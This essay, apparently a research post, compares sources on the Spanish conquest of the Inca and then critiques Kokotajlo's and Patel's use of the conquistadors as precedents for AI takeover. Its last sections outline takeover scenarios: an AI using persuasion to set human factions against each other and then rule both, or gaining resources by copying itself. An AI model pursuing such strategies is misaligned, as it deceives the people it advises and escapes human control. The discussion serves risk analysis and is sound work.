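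In Betanzos's version, the interpreter tells Atahualpa that the friar is a son of the Sun, sent by the Sun to tell him to obey Pizarro, and that the painting in the book says so. Atahualpa opens the book, sees the lines of writing and replies that he is a son of the Sun too. His people shout that he is, and he throws the book away. Here Atahualpa is answering a rival claim to his own title. His family may have wanted to remember the meeting this way, but an interpreter who had to explain a priest, a pope and a written law in Quechua might easily have said something similar.

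Titu Cusi Yupanqui dictated his account in 1570, while ruling at Vilcabamba and negotiating with the Crown over his rights and income. A friar translated it into Spanish and a mestizo secretary wrote it down. Titu Cusi wanted the king to recognise his father, Manco, as Huayna Capac's rightful heir, so he called Atahualpa illegitimate and had no need to portray him as a hero.

In Titu Cusi's account, the quarrel over the book happens before the day of the ambush. Two Spaniards visit Atahualpa, who offers one of them maize beer in a golden cup. The man pours it on the ground. They then show Atahualpa "a letter or book", which they say is the writing of God and the king, and he throws it down because they have insulted him. When he later comes to Cajamarca, his men bring no weapons of war, only ropes and knives for the horses, which they take for a new kind of llama. Titu Cusi says the Spaniards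 killed them like sheep, and that fewer than two hundred out of more than ten thousand escaped.

That death toll is too high, but Spanish accounts partly support the story of the drink. Mena says Hernando Pizarro and Soto only pretended to drink when they visited Atahualpa's camp. Xerez says they claimed to be fasting, but drank when Atahualpa insisted. Covey explains that offering the beer showed that an Inca regarded the strangers as his subjects. Titu Cusi may have heard an exaggerated version of a real refusal, and the Spaniards did not understand why refusing mattered.

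In about 1615, Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, an Andean nobleman from the Ayacucho region, finished an illustrated letter to Philip III that ran to more than a thousand pages. In his version, Atahualpa asks who told the friar these things, and the friar says the book did. Atahualpa leafs through it, complains that it does not speak to him, and throws it down. The complaint is close to the remark in Gómara's account, which had been in print for sixty years.

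Guaman Poma also says that his father went to the coast as Huascar's ambassador and made peace with Pizarro. If the peoples of Peru had accepted the king willingly, there had been no just war, and the Spaniards had no right to live off Indian labour as conquerors. His drawing of the meeting, which Covey reproduces, fits this argument by showing Pizarro kneeling before an enthroned Atahualpa.

Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman, left Cuzco for Spain at about twenty and wrote his history of the conquest in old age. It was published in 1617, after his death. He hated Atahualpa, whose generals had massacred his mother's relatives, yet he denied that Atahualpa threw the book. In his account, the Inca gives a long, courteous answer, the impatient Spaniards start grabbing jewels, and Valverde jumps up in the confusion and drops the book himself. The friar shouts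 at the soldiers to do no harm. Garcilaso puts the dead at about five thousand.

Garcilaso blames the interpreter, Felipillo, who tried to explain the Trinity by saying that God was three and one, which made four. Garcilaso wanted to defend both his parents' peoples, and blaming the interpreter let him excuse both Atahualpa and the friar. He is the least reliable of the four on what happened to the book, because everyone else who describes its fate has Atahualpa throw it. But Betanzos, who knew Quechua as Garcilaso did, also wrote that the interpreter garbled the message, whereas the Spanish participants described pride and blasphemy.

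### What the capture gained

Atahualpa remained useful to Francisco Pizarro because people still obeyed him. Xerez describes lords of thirty thousand subjects coming to kiss the prisoner's hands and feet. According to Hernando Pizarro, Atahualpa had Huascar killed, while a prisoner himself, so that Francisco could not restore Huascar to power.

The ransom came over the mountains on Atahualpa's orders, and small groups of Spaniards could travel in safety. Hernando went on from Huamachuco to the great shrine of Pachacamac with fourteen horsemen and nine foot soldiers. The journey took 22 days, and he says the towns along the mountain road received them with dancing. A young soldier, Gaspar de Marquina, wrote to his father in July 1533 that with Atahualpa a prisoner, a man could go five hundred leagues alone without anyone killing him.

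This supports part of the traditional story. A small force did get control of a large state's roads, storehouses and treasure by seizing one man, but that control depended on keeping him alive, and the Spaniards lost it when they executed him. They then needed other people's help to march on Cuzco through country where his generals still had armies.

### The cords of Jauja

Some of that help came from the Huancas, who lived in the valley of Jauja, on the road between Cajamarca and Cuzco. The Incas had conquered them two or three generations earlier. In early 1533 Atahualpa's general Chalcuchima held their valley, and Hernando Pizarro heard that he had thirty-five thousand men there. The Huancas therefore had reasons to welcome an enemy of Atahualpa's faction.

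Between 1558 and 1561 the Huanca lords of the valley asked the Crown to reward them. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published their files in the early 1970s. The lords had kept their accounts on khipus, the knotted cords that Andean officials used to record numbers. Their record keepers read the khipus aloud, and Spanish clerks wrote down the totals. The lists start with what the Huancas sent to Pizarro at Cajamarca and continue through the wars of the next twenty years. They include the men and women who went as soldiers and porters, as well as llamas, cloth, maize, sandals and many other goods. The keepers listed separately what the Spaniards had simply taken.

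Like the Tlaxcalans, the Huanca lords were asking for favours and had reason to exaggerate. But a soldier's probanza depended on his friends' memories, while the Huancas' lists came from an accounting system that Hernando had seen in use. He wrote in 1533 that when the towns brought the Spaniards fuel, maize, beer or meat, the keepers untied some knots and tied others, and so kept "an exact account". This was 25 years before the Huancas wrote their petition, so he had no reason to help them with it. The cords are probably the best evidence from either conquest of what allies supplied, even if the lords chose which ones to read to the court.

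The Huancas fed the Spaniards, carried their baggage and fought their enemies from 1533 onwards, so it is hard to say that the Spaniards conquered Peru by themselves. The evidence does not show that the Huancas planned the war or could have won it alone. By their own account, they began to help when Pizarro was already at Cajamarca, which gives some support to Diamond's view that early Spanish success attracted allies. However, the Spaniards won the Huancas over by capturing Atahualpa, whose army was occupying the Huancas' valley, rather than by defeating the Huancas themselves.

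Pizarro had local help even before the ambush. Mena reports that Soto befriended a chief whose army the Inca had decimated, and that the chief gave the Spaniards women in gratitude. Xerez describes a nobleman from the San Miguel area who went ahead to Cajamarca for Pizarro. He returned to report that the town was empty and an army was camped outside it, and was so angry at his reception that he seized Atahualpa's envoy by the ears. Xerez leaves out Mena's story of the friendly chief, which would have undermined his boast that so few had done so much.

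Later, Cañaris and Chachapoyas from the north fought for the Spaniards against Manco, as did some of his own Inca relatives. A noblewoman from Huaylas, whose daughter had children with Francisco Pizarro, is said to have sent troops to help him when Manco's army attacked Lima. This claim comes from testimony on behalf of her descendants and calls for the usual caution, but Spanish writers also mention Indians fighting on their side in the sieges of both Cuzco and Lima.

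Historians of Peru have fewer sources on such questions than historians of Mexico. Dyck reports that Covey begins his *Inca Apocalypse* (2020) by observing that few people recorded the last days of Inca rule at the time, and that most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who had taken no part in the conquest. The Andes have no equivalent of the Nahuatl annals, which people wrote for their own towns and which covered the war. Covey fills some of the gap with archaeology and with what both sides believed about the end of the world, which can explain more about how people understood the conquest than about who won a particular battle.

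He also gives examples of Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder for them. The surprise that had worked so well at Cajamarca did not last. According to *Invention of Colonial Andean Worlds*, a review of recent books on the region, Gonzalo Lamana ends his study of these wars in about 1550 because he thinks the Spaniards gained a decisive advantage only then.

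## Which claims in the AI takeover argument rest on conquistador propaganda

The conquests entered the debate about AI because people disagreed about how much power a takeover would need. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly. It can do so with a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and cunning, very little information about the place, and serious quarrels in its own ranks. Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors were counterexamples to the view that an AI starting in a single laboratory, with little money and no army, could win only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. If he is right, a takeover by a modestly superior AI is less implausible than people often think.

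### Kokotajlo's case

Kokotajlo's third example was Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo first heard of him the day he wrote the post. He had guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there must be other such conquerors, and went looking for one. Afonso matters to the argument because neither plague nor civil war helped him, though he wanted ports rather than whole empires and had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro did.

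Kokotajlo did not think technology could explain all this. He asked readers to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted that those warriors would have taken over Mexico, so he concluded that something else must have helped the Spaniards. His "non-expert guess" was strategic and diplomatic cunning. He thought the Spaniards had learned from earlier invasions which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate.

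In his view, better software for drones and missile defence, along with skilful persuasion, might be enough for an AI with similar advantages, and it would not need swarms of tiny robots. It might advise one group of humans against another and end up ruling both, without fighting humans directly.

He was careful about how much he claimed, writing that he was not a historian and that his cases did not prove anything about AI. He later said he had read only Wikipedia articles. He also avoided some of the oldest mistakes by rejecting the story that people took Cortés and Pizarro for gods and by giving Cortés between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan.

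Kokotajlo gave the allies more prominence in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", and argued that a conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He put the indigenous share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent, which is within the range of estimates for the siege. This account differs greatly from Prescott's history of a hero and his few companions. But in Kokotajlo's model the newcomer still does the convincing, whereas Oudijk and Restall think local rulers often did it.

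### The argument over disease

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had said too little about disease. Barnett thought epidemics had brought down the Aztec and Inca empires and that technology and strategy had mattered much less. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without an epidemic, and that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the Spaniards would still have beaten a society a thousand times their size, rather than ten thousand times. Barnett answered that a society with such losses keeps less than a tenth of its strength because its chain of command collapses.

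Kokotajlo at first gave way and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the caveat, saying he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct.

His follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, records the predictions he made before reading a 1,400-page history of both conquests, how confident he was in them, and how they turned out. The book was by "a blind Harvard historian", who can only be Prescott. From it he concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. His main reason was that "Cortes actually ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived".

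The claim that Cortés ruled during those months comes from his second letter, which Prescott believed. Kokotajlo checked his claims against Prescott, a serious historian who on this point was repeating Cortés's legal defence. Kokotajlo also had reasons that do not depend on Cortés's word. Spaniards had provoked the uprising by killing the dancers at Toxcatl, and smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as well as Mexica. But if Moctezuma was still governing that winter, Cortés's record before the epidemic is much less impressive. He had made a valuable alliance and talked or bluffed his way into the capital, and then the Mexica drove him out.

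He should have kept the caveat for Peru. He accepted that the epidemic had helped start the war between Atahualpa and Huascar. That war gave Pizarro an opening and his later allies.

His results for cunning were also weaker than the claim that the post had held up would suggest. He had been 65 per cent confident that he would find the Aztecs at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but he marked the answer "Unclear". Their intelligence about Cortés was much better than he had expected. He did conclude that the Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones.

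### Other replies

A commenter on the follow-up post recommended Restall's *Seven Myths* and warned against relying on a history from Prescott's time. The commenter argued that thinking of Cortés as a conqueror is "essentially just buying into their propaganda", because Spaniards did not control most people in the Americas until much later. The commenter also pointed out that Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture.

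Kokotajlo defended the word "conqueror" by arguing that people have lost once they can no longer get rid of the invaders, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This is a fair definition for someone worried about AI. It also lets historians dispute the date of defeat, and the evidence doesn't favour an early one in Peru, where Lamana dates the Spaniards' decisive advantage to about 1550.

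In another exchange, in the discussion of the talk, Kokotajlo was looking for a ratio between how strong the conquistadors seemed on paper and how strong they proved to be. He said he would have expected them to handle a force ten times their size, yet they had defeated empires ten thousand times bigger. A commenter answered that conquest may spread more like an epidemic. In that case, once a group can use each gain to make the next, the final size of its conquests depends mostly on how much there is to conquer and is weak evidence of the group's original advantage. Kokotajlo agreed and called his own idea "a non-starter".

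### The analogy in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the ratios central again when he introduced an interview with the military historian Si Sheppard (Patel 2026, *Si Sheppard*). He said that a few hundred conquistadors had subjugated empires of millions, often winning battles while outnumbered 100 or even 1,000 to 1, and in many cases without a single casualty. He argued that an AI takeover would therefore not be the first time that an alien force with better technology and "diplomatic cunning" had taken over a much larger established order.

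In the same introduction, Patel said that 99 per cent or more of the Spaniards' fighting force came from the people they were going to subjugate. If Spaniards made up 1 per cent of the force, an enemy with 100 men for every Spaniard had an army of the same size. An enemy with 1,000 men for every Spaniard would have had ten times as many men, and defeating it would still be remarkable but much less mysterious.

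Patel also said the defenders barely understood the newcomers' motives. The Nahua who wrote Book Twelve thought they understood those motives well and compared the Spaniards to pigs hungry for gold, though they were writing with hindsight.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, rather than the conquistadors, as a precedent for sudden takeover. This example avoids relying on Cortés's letters, but the plotters already commanded the country's armed forces, so it doesn't help us judge what a small group of outsiders could do.

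A HeraldNet columnist drew a different lesson from the age of exploration. The columnist thought people following AI were in roughly the same position as Europeans who had to judge the new lands from adventurers' dispatches. The adventurers had "every incentive to hype" what they might find, because their reports helped pay for the next voyage. The Spanish sources support this comparison well, since Pizarro courted his departing veterans for that kind of publicity.

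### The historical claims one by one

The table covers the claims that Kokotajlo and Patel rely on most. An entry can have two verdicts because a claim often combines a well-attested event with a doubtful explanation.

| Claim | Earliest source | Independent evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 Spaniards took on an empire of millions | Cortés's letters | A petition of 1519 with 346 signatures | Supported for the landing; doubtful as a count of the winning side |
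| Cortés destroyed his ships to prevent retreat | Cortés, 1520 | Velázquez sent an army once he had news of the expedition, so Cortés had good reason to stop messages | Grounding of the ships supported; motive doubtful |
| The Spaniards were cut off from resupply | Inferred from the loss of the ships | Narváez's men joined Cortés in 1520, and more ships followed | Plausible for the first winter; wrong from mid-1520 |
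| Cortés ruled for months through a captive Moctezuma | Cortés, 1520 | Some of his enemies swore to the imprisonment, years later | Captivity at some point supported; the months of rule rest on self-serving testimony |
| The Spaniards had superior diplomatic cunning | Cortés's letters, then Gómara | Díaz describes Cempoalans tricking Cortés into settling their quarrel | Rests largely on self-serving testimony; greater experience of invasion supported |
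| Cortés launched the uprising against the Mexica | Cortés's letters | Gómara credits the ruler of Cempoala with proposing a league; Díaz denies it | Rests on self-serving testimony |
| Cortés ruled Mexico within two years | Cortés, 1522 | Nahua accounts confirm the fall of Tenochtitlan; other regions fought on for decades | Fall of the capital supported; mastery of Mexico doubtful |
| 168 men seized Atahualpa at Cajamarca | Participants' reports and the ransom list, 1533–1534 | Participants who disliked one another agree, and Andean authors also describe the ambush | Supported |
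| Spaniards won at odds of 100 or 1,000 to 1, often without loss | Cortés on Tlaxcala, 1520 | Díaz remembered much smaller armies, and nobody counted them | The ratios rest on self-serving testimony; heavy odds at Tlaxcala supported |

Kokotajlo's account of the uprising also has a mistake that makes Cortés look more powerful than he was. In it, the Spaniards flee Tenochtitlan in 1520 and take shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was "thinking about rebelling" against the Aztecs. Cortés then makes an alliance with the Tlaxcalans and starts a general revolt. In fact, the Mexica had never ruled Tlaxcala. It had its own long-running war with them, and it had already been allied with Cortés for about ten months.

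Of the cases in the table, Cajamarca holds up best, as a precedent for a kidnapping rather than a battle. Kokotajlo gets one detail wrong when he writes that Pizarro's men killed Atahualpa's retinue with "a volley of gunfire". They had few guns, which did little of the killing.

### What the argument loses

Kokotajlo's premise about disunity has the best evidence of his four. Lawsuits and accounts by men on both sides record Cortés's quarrel with Velázquez and Pizarro's with Almagro. But the quarrels sometimes helped the conquerors, as when Narváez's men ended up reinforcing Cortés.

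The premise about information is also partly true. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. He learned quickly because Malinche and the Cempoalans told him what he needed to know, but the Cempoalans had their own plans. A newcomer who relies on such informants can learn a lot and still attack the wrong town, as Cortés did at Tizapancingo.

The claim that the Spaniards won with a thousandth of their enemy's troops is accurate only about their numbers at the start of the war. By the siege, Cortés belonged to a coalition that may well have outnumbered the defenders, and the claim omits the allies who made up most of it.

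The weakest premise is that the conquistadors had an advantage in cunning. Kokotajlo anticipated this and wrote that if they had no such advantage, his conclusion would be "even stronger", since they would have won with less. That follows only if nothing else explains the victory. The allies' own aims, the ships and the epidemics could all help explain it, and a small AI might have no equivalent of any of them. The same problem affects his hypothetical of 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment. They might well have failed, but they would also have had no ships bringing more men and powder, so their failure would not show that a lack of cunning was the cause.

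Kokotajlo also argued that he had not cherry-picked his cases, because the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. Restall counts more failed expeditions than successful ones. Asked about this after the talk, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He can still argue that luck alone is a poor explanation for the fall of both of the largest empires. But those empires were also the places where an invader could find resentful subjects, a tribute system and a single ruler to seize.

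### Winning through allies

Kokotajlo's warning would still be serious without any of the doubtful claims in the table. Tlaxcala, Huejotzingo and the Huancas all had good reasons to help the Spaniards, and did not need to think they were gods. The allies got what they most wanted when their enemies fell, yet within forty years Huejotzingo was begging the king to lower its tribute. Historians who stress the allies' decisions strengthen the warning, because those decisions were often sensible and the allies still lost control of the result. Their experience closely resembles the scenario in which AI advisers help one group of people to victory and then use the people who obey them to put down the rest.

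The Spaniards' eventual dominance is difficult to explain. Kokotajlo wondered why no ambitious local ruler had exploited their quarrels and taken power instead. He attributed the Spaniards' success partly to cunning but "mostly" to other things, which he did not identify. The most important was probably their ships, which Townsend stressed. The Spaniards fought as part of a coalition, and they could keep sending for recruits while epidemics were killing their allies' people. A Tlaxcalan lord who got rid of Cortés would soon have had to deal with another captain. By Kokotajlo's own account, Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and still lost.

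The Spaniards also had the backing of the Crown, which could turn a captain's promises and thefts into offices, grants and tribute, and which eventually brought the captains themselves under its control. Kokotajlo acknowledges that claiming to represent a great state may have been crucial at first, but he calls the conquests examples of "non-state entities conquering states" because Spain committed only a small part of its strength. That is a reasonable description of the men at Cajamarca in 1532, but a poor one of the power that governed Peru forty years later.

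An AI might find its own equivalent of the ships, perhaps by running more copies of itself or winning a government's support. The allies' experience would then be a good reason to fear the AI, but it would no longer be the small, isolated force that Kokotajlo set out to describe. Without such support, it would be more like the expeditions that starved.
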